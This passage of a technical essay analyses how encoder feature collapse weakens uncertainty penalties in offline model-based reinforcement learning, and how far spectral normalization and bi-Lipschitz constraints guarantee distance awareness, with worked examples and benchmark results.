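Σ [ ‖∇Q(s,a)‖² − γ ∇Q(s,a)·∇Q(s′,a′) ]

where ∇Q is the derivative of Q with respect to the weights. For the last layer's weights, ∇Q is just the feature vector. Because of the minus sign, the sum falls as consecutive features align. If (s′,a′) also occurs in the data, the first term limits its features, but for an unrecorded pair no such limit exists. The theorem assumes a perfect fit to the data and a particular kind of noise, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice of noise a modelling assumption.

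The effect matters for performance. CQL is a standard method for offline learning, and adding a term that kept the dot products small raised its average score on 17 Atari games from 43.7 to 56.9 when it learned from 1% of the data. The link to uncertainty penalties is less certain. A dot product can grow because the feature vectors get longer, and doubling every feature quadruples all dot products without changing any relative distance. Kumar and colleagues also did not test a distance-based penalty, though it is reasonable to guess from their results that such a penalty would fail to distinguish an unrecorded action from a recorded one.

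Offline data can make merged states harder to notice. Some methods cut recordings into short segments for training. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers two paths whose states have the same features for H steps before the paths end differently. It proves that the training data can't distinguish the paths if the segments are H steps long and none includes either ending. The proof assumes the features are already merged, so it explains why training may not separate them, but not how they merged.

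In world models that predict their own features, a guard against constant features doesn't determine the distances between states, as Fang and colleagues' three-point example showed. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* compares how well models detect irreversible changes in four simulated environments. LeWM had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.59, which is close to chance, while the paper's own method scored between 0.95 and 1.00. But that method learns a directed distance, which can differ depending on the direction of travel between two states. Part of the gap may therefore come from using a directed distance instead of a symmetric one, rather than from lost information.

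### Narrow feature layers

Some encoders discard information by design. GPDNN, an earlier deep-kernel model, has a layer that reduces its features to 25 numbers before they reach the Gaussian process. Van Amersfoort and colleagues removed this layer because they thought it increased the risk of feature collapse, and gave the Gaussian process all 640 features of their network.

For a linear layer, the loss is a matter of counting. If it turns 640 numbers into 25, its input can change in at least 615 independent directions without any effect on the output. But that doesn't show that novel states differ from familiar ones in those directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues didn't vary the width on its own either, so the harm from the 25-number layer remains a conjecture. (Their deep kernels with constrained encoders did detect novel images better, but the constrained and unconstrained encoders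 were different networks.)

Features can collapse even in a wide layer. After Yang and colleagues trained their 2,048-feature network on slides of colon tissue, the features varied in only about five directions.

### The cost of keeping everything

Discarding information also helps make generalization possible. Wilson and colleagues defend the marginal likelihood partly on the ground that a bias towards compression may play a major role in how well large networks generalize.

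Suppose ten details of the Jenga robot's workshop have no effect on the tower, such as whether the blinds are down or a chair is in view. These details allow 1,024 combinations, and if they stay the same during each attempt, the 720 recordings cover at most 720 of them. An encoder that kept every detail distinct would therefore make at least 304 harmless combinations look new. Dropping the ten details would make all 1,024 look familiar.

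An eleventh detail can bring the tower down, but it never varied in the recordings. A model that tends to discard whatever doesn't help prediction will discard this detail too. Discarding more details reduces false alarms and makes better use of limited data, but it also means missing more dangers. As the case of the two measurements showed, we can't determine from the recordings alone how much the model should discard.

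Yang and colleagues' 2025 results show both sides of the trade-off. DINOv2's features were excellent for flagging images from other datasets, but they did badly on novel images from the same dataset that belonged to classes left out of training, such as forests in satellite pictures. Catching 95% of those novel images meant wrongly flagging 79.7% of the familiar ones. Using the classifier's own features, which were trained to tell similar classes apart, meant wrongly flagging somewhat fewer, 64.4%.

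Training for robustness can make a network discard even more information. A common defence against tampered images teaches a classifier to give the same answer for all small changes to an image. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained this way were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes that altered the correct label. The defence teaches the network to ignore small changes even when they matter, as a few pixels might when they show the edge of a step.

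## How feature collapse gives a policy a direction with low penalty and growing error

An encoder that gives novel states the features of familiar ones can harm a policy only if the policy reaches those novel states. Policy training may lead the policy there, because it adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the penalized reward.

1. The penalty depends on an input x only through its features f(x).
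2. The policy can change x in some direction v that barely changes f(x).
3. The predicted reward rises along v.
4. The true error grows along v.
5. Training raises the predicted reward minus the penalty, so it moves the policy along v.

A low-penalty direction is one along which the penalty barely rises while the true error grows.

A penalty based on distance or density scores on features depends on f(x) alone by design, but the other claims can fail. A policy can change later states only through its actions, so v has to be a change that some sequence of actions brings about. A robot arm can't repaint the workshop walls, even if the encoder ignores their colour, but it can push a block near the base of the tower and make the tower twist. The error also may not grow, because some of the differences the encoder discards don't affect what happens next. The claim about predicted reward is the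 most doubtful, because the reward prediction often depends on the same features as the penalty.

### The slope of the penalized reward

Let R(x) be the predicted reward, so that the penalized reward is R(x) − λU(f(x)). If the input moves a small distance t along v, the predicted reward changes by about t ∇R·v, where the gradient ∇R lists how fast R changes with each input. The features change by about t Jv. Here J is the encoder's Jacobian, a table with one row per feature and one column per input, whose entries are the rates at which each feature changes with each input. The score U then changes by about t ∇U·(Jv). Dividing by t gives the slope of the penalized reward along v:

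∇R·v − λ ∇U·(Jv)

Gradient-based training moves the policy along v when this slope is positive. If Jv = 0, the slope's penalty term is zero for every U and every λ. Any rise in predicted reward along v is then enough to move the policy, even if λ is raised from 10 to 10,000.

This holds only for small steps. Suppose one of the features is x₂². Its rate of change is zero at x₂ = 0, so the penalty doesn't change to first order there. But at x₂ = 3 the feature is 9, and a distance-based penalty will be high. The penalty stays low over a long path only if Jv stays near zero along the whole path.

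The penalty can also be flat for reasons unrelated to the encoder. Squared distance has zero slope at the data, so a policy gains from a small first step away from the data whenever that step raises the predicted reward. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* that ensemble disagreement can have local minima away from the data, where a gradient-based search may settle. With two ensemble members, for example, the disagreement is zero wherever their predictions are equal.

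For a whole plan, Suh and colleagues compute the slope with respect to each action. The action at step 3 changes the states at steps 4, 5 and so on, so its slope adds up a reward term and a penalty term for each of those steps. Their penalty measures distance directly in the space of states and actions. If it measured distance between features instead, J would appear in every penalty term that passes through a state, and a direction that the encoder erases would contribute nothing to those terms.

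### A worked example

Suppose the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder produces the features (x₁, εx₂), where ε is a small positive number. The training data cover the relevant values of x₁ but all have x₂ = 0. The model predicts a reward of x₂, while the true reward is x₂ − x₂², so the error is x₂². The penalty score is the distance to the data in feature space, u = ε|x₂|. The value of λ is 10.

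For positive x₂, the slope of the penalized reward is 1 − 10ε.

| x₂ | Predicted reward | True reward | Error | Penalized reward, ε = 0.01 | Penalized reward, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | −20 | 25 | 4.5 | −5 |

With ε = 0.01, the slope is 0.9 everywhere to the right of the data, so training keeps increasing x₂ until something else stops it, such as a limit on the robot's motors. At x₂ = 5, the weighted penalty is 0.5 and the error is 25, so the policy appears to get a reward of 4.5 but actually gets −20.

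With ε = 0.2, the slope is −1 and the policy stays at the data. This is safe, but the policy misses the best true reward, which is 0.25 at x₂ = 0.5. Keeping distances in feature space gives the penalty some effect on the policy but does not make the penalty accurate.

The behaviour changes at λε = 1, so a λ above 100 would also hold the policy back when ε is 0.01. If ε is exactly zero, no λ is large enough. But the encoder doesn't shrink x₁, so if the same penalty covers departures in x₁, going 0.1 beyond the recorded range would add a penalty of more than 10. The same λ applies to every direction, while the encoder may shrink each one by a different factor.

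The threshold is sharp because the penalty uses unsquared distance. With squared distance, the penalized reward is x₂ − λε²x₂², which peaks at x₂ = 1/(2λε²). The peak is at 1.25 for ε = 0.2, where the true reward is already slightly negative (about −0.31), and at 500 for ε = 0.01. The policy eventually stops, but reducing ε by a factor of ten moves the stopping point a hundred times further out.

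### When reward and penalty share the same features

The example takes for granted that the predicted reward rises along a direction that the encoder nearly erases. In many world models it can't. If the reward prediction is a function ρ of the same features, then R(x) = ρ(f(x)), and the slope becomes

(∇ρ − λ∇U)·(Jv)

When Jv = 0, the whole expression is zero. The model also predicts the same next features for both states, so the predicted return, like the penalty, is the same for both, and the objective does not favour the novel state over the familiar one.

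The result is similar when the features nearly collapse. If the reward prediction rises by g for each unit of the second feature, the slope in the example is ε(g − 10). Shrinking ε makes the slope smaller but doesn't change its sign. To predict a reward of x₂ from a feature equal to 0.01x₂, the model would need g = 100. The second feature never varies in the training data, so fitting the data doesn't require such a large weight, and weight decay would shrink it. The example therefore fits a model that gets its reward from something other than the collapsed features, or one with an unusually steep reward prediction.

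Feature collapse can still lead to harm in three situations, and they differ in how strongly training pushes the policy towards the novel states.

The reward may come from a different source than the features used for the penalty. A designer may take the reward from a speed sensor and the penalty from camera features, or give the reward model its own encoder. An agent that trains in the real environment receives its reward from that environment, while a penalty on its features is supposed to keep it away from unfamiliar states. In each case, moving in a direction v can increase the reward (∇R·v > 0) without changing the features (Jv = 0). Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for speed and has no recordings of ice. A frozen yard may offer a faster route, and if the encoder gives it the features of a dry yard, the penalty doesn't discourage the robot from crossing it. The speed reading can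 be accurate while the predicted risk of a fall is wrong, and the robot learns about that risk only by falling.

**A shared encoder and indifferent drift.** If reward and penalty both come from the collapsed features, training doesn't push the policy towards the novel state, but it doesn't hold the policy back either. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use such a design to train language models on human feedback. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, turns each answer into a feature vector e and predicts the reward as a weighted sum of its entries. The uncertainty score comes from e as well:

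u = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where b is a constant and M summarizes the feature vectors of the training answers. Two answers with the same e get the same reward and the same uncertainty, however different their quality. Their method looks for the worst plausible weights rather than subtracting u from each answer's reward, but any weights give the two answers the same score.

The policy can drift even when actions have the same score. It uses the same weights in many situations, so an update that improves its behaviour in one situation changes its behaviour in others. Many training objectives also reward randomness in the choice of actions, including the one in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020). If ten actions have the same penalized return and only one of them appears in the data, a policy trained with such an objective takes the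 recorded action about a tenth of the time. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can limit the drift. Zhang and colleagues apply such a penalty to the language model. It compares the probabilities of answers, so it works even between answers with identical features.

Merging states can also do harm when the policy changes for a good reason. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an agent that reaches a common state most of the time and a rare one otherwise. The encoder merges the two, which is adequate for the old policy because the agent's usual action is worth about the same in both. The merge becomes inadequate when the policy switches to another action, which earns 2 in the common state but loses 2 divided by the probability of reaching the rare state when taken there. If that probability is 0.1, the loss is 20, and always taking the new action earns 0.9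 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 on average. An agent that has tried the action only in the common state expects to earn 2.

A world model's predictions depend on the action as well as the features, so even wrong predictions can vary widely between actions. If the model predicts that an unfamiliar action leads to the features of a good familiar state, the predicted return is high and a penalty on those features is low. In this case, training pushes the policy towards the model's error. Seo and colleagues' simulated car, which reappeared in a safe place, is an example.

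Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a region where every reward is negative, but the policy that collected the data almost never took that action. The model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to a state in that region, so the best policy in the model always takes the action. Ordinary training would hardly correct this, because an error of 20 on one transition in 10,000 adds only 0.002 to the average error.

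The same problem arises in planning and safety training. Some planners search for actions whose predicted final features are close to those of a goal image. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) observes that this objective doesn't require the actions or the predicted features to resemble the training data, so optimized plans can leave the data, though not all do. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that a safety policy can exploit imagined transitions outside the data and overestimate safety. To address this, it includes epistemic uncertainty in the safety margin.

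That remedy can work because the action may be unfamiliar. In Seo and colleagues' tests, a density score detected many more unsafe states when it included the action. The penalty is therefore most likely to be high at the first unusual action from a familiar state. If the model then predicts familiar features and the policy returns to ordinary actions, every later step looks normal. For example, a push that twists the tower might be slightly unusual, but if the model then represents the tower as upright, pulling a block from it looks ordinary.

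### Why searching through many candidates makes it worse

Optimization can select errors even when they don't grow steadily in one direction. In the earlier example of a hundred equally good plans, choosing the highest estimate selected the largest overestimate, an effect Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the average overestimate when candidates also differ in true quality:

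√(V(1 − r)) · m_N

V is the variance of the errors, r is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects true quality, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If all plans are equally good (r = 0) and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the overestimate is about 5.0 for 100 candidates and 7.7 for 10,000. If half of the variation reflects true quality (r = 0.5), the overestimate for 100 candidates falls to about 3.5. The formula assumes independent errors, but similar policies have similar errors, so a training run that tries a million policies has far fewer than a million independent errors.

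The size of the errors matters more than the number of candidates, and errors are largest where data are scarce. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains how this leads a policy to favour actions with few records. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.5 and 100 recorded trials, while twenty others have a true average of 0 and one trial each. If the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the well-tested action will be close to 0.5, but the highest estimate among the other twenty will average about 1.87, so a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will usually pick one with a true average of 0.

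A penalty of two standard errors fixes this, at least on average. It subtracts 0.2 from the well-tested action, leaving 0.3, and 2 from each of the others, leaving the best of them at −0.13. But if the penalty comes from features that make all 21 actions look equally familiar, it subtracts 0.2 from each. This can't change their ranking, so the best untested action still ranks first, with 1.67 against 0.3 for the well-tested one.

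As before, this happens only if the candidates have different estimates but the same penalty. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that optimization can exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data, because the resulting policy may depend on predictions outside that data.

### What the MOPO guarantee requires

The proof by Yu and colleagues that a penalized return is a lower bound on the real one rests on one condition about u. Let d(s,a) measure how far the model's predicted distribution of next states is from the true one. Then the condition is

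d(s,a) ≤ u(s,a) for every state s and action a

The weight is λ = γc, where γ is the discount factor and c limits how much a wrong next state can change the return. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, one valid choice is c = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which makes λ = 9. A wrong prediction at one step can inflate the return by at most λd(s,a), and the penalty subtracts at least that much. Adding this up over all steps gives

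real return of π ≥ penalized return of π in the model

for every policy π. The proof treats the reward function as known, but it extends to a learned reward if u also covers errors in the reward.

A second result concerns the policy π̂ that maximizes the penalized return. Let η(π) be the real return of π, and ε_u(π) the discounted total of u that π accumulates in the model. Then

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε_u(π) for every policy π

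One λε_u(π) is the penalty, and the other allows for the model underestimating π's return. The policy that collected the data should mostly visit states with small u, so the learned policy should be at least nearly as good.

Feature collapse breaks the condition because a penalty of the form U(f(s), a) has one value for all the states that share a feature vector. To satisfy the condition, that value must be at least as large as the worst error among them. Suppose the model's error for a given pull is 0.05 with the upright tower and 0.9 with the twisting tower, and both have the same features. A penalty fitted to the recordings will be near 0.05, which is too low for the twisting tower. Raising it to 0.9 satisfies the condition, but then every ordinary pull also gets a penalty of 0.9. This makes ε_u large even for the policy that collected the data, so the second result gives only a weak guarantee.

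The possible damage depends on how often the policy visits such states in the model. The real return can fall below the penalized return by up to λ times the discounted sum of d − u over the steps where d is larger than u. In the tower example, where returns lie between −10 and 10, a gap of 0.85 on a single undiscounted step can put the real return 9 × 0.85 = 7.65 below the penalized return. The designer fixes U before the policy is trained, so a high predicted reward in those states will make the policy visit them more often.

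Jin and colleagues prove that a penalty computed from features can satisfy such a condition. Their penalty has the same form as the score b√(eᵀM⁻¹e) above, with the features of a state and action in place of e. Their theorem assumes that the true rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. Two states with the same features then have the same rewards and transition probabilities for every action, so the assumption rules out harmful collapse.

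The bound of Zhang and colleagues is less strict. It assumes a very wide network and a true reward that is linear in e up to a bounded remainder, which appears in the bound as a constant added to u. They leave the constant out when comparing answers because it is the same for all of them. But if a good answer and a bad one have the same e, their true rewards can differ only in the remainder, and the size of that difference can't be inferred from a small u for both.

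### What the image-based guarantee leaves out

Rafailov and colleagues' method, LOMPO, applies the approach of Yu and colleagues in feature space to avoid the computation required by an ensemble that predicts whole images. One encoder turns images into latent states, several models predict the next latent state, and the penalty is their disagreement. The models must share one latent space so that their predictions can be compared. LOMPO did well on simulated tasks and on a real robot that had to close a drawer.

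Its guarantee has the same form as before:

return of π in the true latent process ≥ penalized return of π in the learned latent model

The "true latent process" is a hypothetical environment whose states are the latent states. Rafailov and colleagues assume that it exists, meaning that the current latent state and action determine the probabilities of the next latent state. In their formal setup, this process also drives the real environment, and the images only display its state. If the encoder recovered that state exactly, the guarantee would carry over to the real environment.

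With feature collapse it doesn't. The difference between the real return and the penalized return has two parts:

(real return − return in the latent process) + (return in the latent process − penalized return)

The guarantee makes the second part at least zero but doesn't limit the first, which contains the effect of everything the encoder has erased. If a plan has a penalized return of 9, a return of 10 in the latent process and a real return of −5 because the tower was twisting, the guarantee holds and the tower still falls. (LOMPO also trains its encoder to reconstruct the images, which gives it a reason to keep visible details, though only those in the training images.)

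Collapse can violate the assumption about the latent process, because two real states with the same latent state may lead to different latent states after the same action. But if the encoder also merges the outcomes, the predictions look perfect. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* for two actions that lead from the same state to visibly different outcomes. When the encoder gives both outcomes the same features, a model can predict those features with zero error. Every member of an ensemble can do the same, and their disagreement is then zero.

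Trying to work backwards reveals the merger. A network that has to infer the action from the features before and after it can't tell which of the two actions occurred. Shi and colleagues show that its average squared error is at least

p(1 − p)‖a₁ − a₂‖² / k

where p is the probability of the first action and k is the number of values that describe an action. For two equally likely actions with values 0 and 1, the error can't fall below 0.25. Adding this error to the training loss therefore discourages the encoder from merging the outcomes. But it needs transitions with recorded actions, so it can't directly penalize the merger of a familiar state with one that is missing from the data.

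Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound that includes the encoder. It limits the gap between the real return and the return in the world model, using prediction errors measured on the current policy's own data. The bound holds only if the new policy stays very close to the current one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy can raise an action's probability by only about 1% of its current value. A related theorem shows that states with similar features have similar values with high probability, but that probability is over the states the current policy visits. Neither result covers a novel state far outside the policy's data.

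Distance offers another way to bound the error. Suh and colleagues use the fact that if the error changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input space, then the error at x is at most

error at the nearest data point + L × distance to that point

They apply this to a smoothed distance and suggest estimating L from the data. If the encoder shrinks distances by a factor of ε, the same bound in terms of feature distance needs L/ε instead of L. In the worked example, the error x₂² rises at a rate of at most 10 up to x₂ = 5. With ε = 0.01, a valid penalty would have to multiply feature distance by 1,000, whereas λ was 10. To choose a safe multiplier, a designer has to know the smallest value of ε in any direction, which is the encoder's lower Lipschitz constant.

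## What spectral normalization and bi-Lipschitz constraints guarantee, and how they score on fixed test sets

Nobody can find an encoder's lower Lipschitz constant by checking every pair of inputs, so several methods try to build a lower limit into the network itself. They aim for a bi-Lipschitz map, one that neither shrinks nor stretches any distance by more than fixed factors. For an encoder f, this requires two positive constants a and b such that, for every pair of inputs,

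a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

If a is 0.5 and b is 2, two inputs that are 10 apart have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound rules out exact feature collapse, because different inputs can't have identical features. The upper bound stops small changes in the input, such as camera noise, from moving the features far.

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried to satisfy both halves of the bi-Lipschitz constraint with spectral normalization and residual connections. Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), combines the normalized encoder and Gaussian process described earlier.

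### Spectral normalization limits stretching

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The largest factor by which W can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, or spectral norm. Spectral normalization estimates this value at every training step and, if the estimate σ̂ is above a chosen bound c, replaces W with cW/σ̂. For example, if the estimate is 3 and the bound is 0.9, it multiplies every entry of W by 0.3.

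Computing singular values exactly at every training step would take too long, so spectral normalization estimates the largest one by power iteration. Power iteration starts with an arbitrary vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector further toward the direction that W stretches most. Suppose W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and the starting vector is (1, 1). After one round the two coordinates are in the ratio 9 to 1, and after two rounds 81 to 1. W stretches the starting vector by a factor of 2.24, the vector after one round by 2.98, and the vector after two rounds by 3.00. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues, 2026) explains that one round per training step is often enough, because the layer stores the vector and continues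 from it at the next step.

These estimates approach the true value from below, so the real norm can be slightly above c. For convolutions with filters wider than one pixel, van Amersfoort and colleagues use an approximation that takes less compute but can also be too low. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel of the features by its typical spread, can also stretch distances. In 15 trained Wide ResNets (a common image network with residual connections), they found that 95% of channels stretched distances, by a factor of up to about 12. They therefore bound the batch normalization layers as well, whereas SNGP bounds only the convolutions.

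Even a perfectly enforced bound limits only stretching. A matrix of zeros has a largest singular value of 0, so it satisfies the bound for every c, yet it gives all inputs the same features. Rescaling a matrix also doesn't restore a direction that the matrix nearly erases. If W stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.001, rescaling it so that its largest singular value is 0.9 changes these factors to 0.9 and 0.0003.

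### A lower bound from residual connections

The lower half of the bound has to come from the residual connections. A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g is the learned change. Suppose g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, and c is below 1. Then g can't fully cancel the difference between two inputs. The reverse triangle inequality says that a sum of two vectors is at least as long as the difference between their lengths, so

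‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖x − x′‖

If c is 0.3 and the inputs are 10 apart, g can reduce that distance by at most 3, so the features are at least 7 apart. The ordinary triangle inequality gives an upper factor of 1 + c. For a network of L blocks, the bounds are (1 − c)^L and (1 + c)^L. If g has several layers, its factor is at most the product of the layers' factors, so two layers with norms of 0.9 give at most 0.81.

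Liu and colleagues state this result for c ≤ 1, but the guarantee requires c < 1. At c = 1 the lower bound is zero, and choosing g(x) = −x makes the block map every input to zero. An appendix to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a higher lower bound of 1/(1 + c) per block. The function g(x) = −cx is a counterexample to that bound, because it satisfies the condition but makes the block multiply every distance by 1 − c. At c = 0.5 that factor is 0.5, below the stated bound of 0.67.

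Ten such blocks in a row also show that (1 − c)^L is the best bound possible without further assumptions. It falls quickly:

| c | Lower bound after ten blocks | Upper bound after ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

A trained network may shrink distances far less than the lower bound allows, but a designer who relies on the guarantee has to assume the worst case.

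A smaller c makes the guarantee stronger but the network less flexible. At c = 0.1, ten blocks can change the ratio between two distances by a factor of at most about 7. Photographs of a cat and a dog in the same pose may differ less in their pixels than two photographs of the same cat, so a good classifier may need to change such ratios by more than a factor of 7.

The derivation also requires each block to output as many numbers as it receives, since otherwise it couldn't add x to g(x). Smith and colleagues prove that an encoder with fewer outputs than inputs can't have a positive lower bound, and they note that the image encoders in this line of work all reduce the size of their input.

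### From feature distance to true error

Suppose nonetheless that the lower bound holds. It can then replace ε, the factor by which the encoder shrinks distances, in the earlier error bound based on distance to the data. With e₀ for the error at a training input x₀, and Lₑ for the largest change in error per unit of input distance, the bound becomes

e(x) ≤ e₀ + Lₑ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / (1 − c)^L

With e₀ = 0.05, Lₑ = 2, a feature distance of 0.1 and ten blocks again, the error is at most about 0.62 at c = 0.1. The limit rises to about 205 at c = 0.5 and about two billion at c = 0.9. If no error in the task can exceed 20, the last two limits add no information. A designer could still make the penalty safe by multiplying feature distance by Lₑ/(1 − c)^L, but at c = 0.9 that multiplier is 20 billion, so the policy could hardly leave the recorded states.

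Another difficulty is that Lₑ can be large. In the earlier example of the robot at the edge of a step, two centimetres separate a safe foothold from a fall. If a wrongly predicted fall counts as an error of 1, Lₑ is at least 50 per metre. With images, a large error can occur a very short pixel distance from the data, which makes Lₑ even larger.

### The values of c in use

In practice, c is usually too large for the lower bound to apply. Smith and colleagues report that earlier work on distance awareness typically used values between 3 and 6. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. At c = 3, the factor 1 − c is −2, and distances are never negative, so the inequality holds for every encoder, including one that maps every input to the same point. The constraint also permits g(x) = −x.

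Liu and colleagues leave c adjustable because, in practice, dropout and batch normalization also rescale g. The true Lipschitz constant of g can therefore be larger or smaller than the c a designer sets.

Smith and colleagues measured what trained networks do when nothing guarantees a lower bound. They trained small Wide ResNets on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, and checked whether g shrank the difference in coarse content between pairs of images. Coarse content is roughly what remains after blurring. If g shrinks this difference, the block can't cancel it. With c below 1, this condition held in every case they checked. With c = 6, it held for 95% of cases in the first block and 92% in the second. With no spectral normalization, it held for 100% and 86%. In the two later blocks, it held in every case under every setting.

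Trained networks thus mostly kept coarse differences between natural images, even when the constraint didn't force them to or wasn't applied. Networks with a large c broke the condition more often early in training but satisfied it later. Smith and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this.

SNGP and two relatives discussed below, DUQ and DDU, remain available in the 2026 software library of Hofman and colleagues. In recent work, Schäfer and colleagues add two spectrally normalized layers on top of a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They state that this enforces only the upper bound, and only in the added layers. For the lower bound, they assume that pretraining has kept the transformer from collapsing.

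They tested the method mainly on finding wrong labels in medical and industrial images, which doesn't check that assumption. The new layers have no residual connections, and the function between them sets negative values to zero, so they could also merge inputs that the transformer had kept apart. The earlier results for the pretrained DINOv2 network suggest that the assumption is more reasonable for images from a very different source than for new classes within a familiar one.

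### Gradient penalties and reversible networks

DUQ (van Amersfoort et al., 2020), which measures distances to class centres, uses a two-sided gradient penalty instead. The penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the length of the network's gradient with respect to the input moves above or below a fixed value. Unlike spectral normalization, it directly discourages a network whose output does not depend on its input.

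But the penalty is a soft constraint, so training can improve the fit while increasing the penalty. A gradient of the right length also doesn't rule out collapse in particular directions. For example, the map f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere but erases x₂. In a comparison by van Amersfoort and colleagues, DUQ took 3.5 times as long to run as a standard network, and they describe the method's stability as sensitive to the weight of the penalty.

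Liu and colleagues argue that a gradient penalty is poorly suited to residual blocks. If x is a single number, the slope of the block's output, x + g(x), is 1 plus the slope of g. A penalty that pushes the total slope towards 1 therefore pushes the slope of g towards 0, so the block may learn nothing and just pass its input through.

Reversible networks come closest to a guarantee. One can recompute each layer's input from its output, and the layers never reduce the size of the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that this approach can guarantee a bi-Lipschitz encoder but needs considerably more memory and can be hard to train. Postels and colleagues left such networks out of their experiments because the feature size is fixed and training is often unstable.

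Being invertible is also weaker than being bi-Lipschitz. The function x³ is invertible, but it maps 0 and 0.01 to 0 and 0.000001, and it shrinks smaller distances around 0 by an even larger factor. Building the network from residual blocks with c below 1 is one way to guarantee a lower bound, again with the factor (1 − c)^L.

### Detecting images from another dataset

Researchers usually test these constraints by training a classifier on one set of images and checking whether its uncertainty is higher on another set. Liu and colleagues also used two-dimensional toy data, training four versions of a six-layer residual network on two interlocking crescents of points. The version with spectral normalization alone had better-organized features, but its ordinary output layer was still confident far from the data. The version with a Gaussian process alone was also too confident there, because its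 features mixed novel points with familiar ones. Only the version with both had low confidence away from the crescents. This is a favourable case because each layer had 128 units for an input of two numbers, so the network did not have to discard any information.

The usual image test pairs CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with SVHN, photographs of house numbers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep kernels on CIFAR-10 and used AUROC to measure how well the kernels' uncertainty scores separated SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images.

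| Deep kernel | Unconstrained encoder (VGG-19) | Constrained encoder (Wide ResNet) |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

The first unconstrained kernel did no better than chance at detecting novel inputs, although it classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. High accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't show whether an uncertainty score distinguishes novel inputs from familiar ones.

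The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalization, however, because the two columns also differ in architecture. VGG-19 is an older design without residual connections. In the same paper, an ordinary Wide ResNet with neither spectral normalization nor a Gaussian process reached 0.932 using only its class probabilities, so the change of architecture may explain much of the improvement. The comparison doesn't include a deep kernel on a Wide ResNet without spectral normalization, which would have separated the two effects. The constrained version of GPDNN, which van Amersfoort and colleagues call DUE, came close to an ensemble of five networks (0.967).

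Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, adding spectral normalization and the Gaussian process separately to the same Wide ResNet and training each version ten times. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most of the novel images with few false alarms. CIFAR-100 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10, but from 100 other classes.

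| Version | CIFAR-10, then SVHN | CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, then SVHN | CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

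Each column names the training set first and the source of the novel images second. Adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian process improved detection in all four tests, by between 0.014 and 0.055. This is the best evidence here that spectral normalization itself helps, because nothing else differs between the third and fourth rows. The gain can't come from a guaranteed lower bound, since these encoders reduce the size of their input. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, neither spectral normalization nor the Gaussian process helped on its own. SNGP took about 6 milliseconds per image, and the ensemble took about 38.

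Other groups found a smaller advantage for SNGP over a standard network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.940 for SNGP and 0.932 for an ordinary Wide ResNet when the novel images were house numbers. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports 0.940 for SNGP and 0.944 for the standard network on house numbers, but SNGP did better when the novel images came from CIFAR-100 (0.911 against 0.894).

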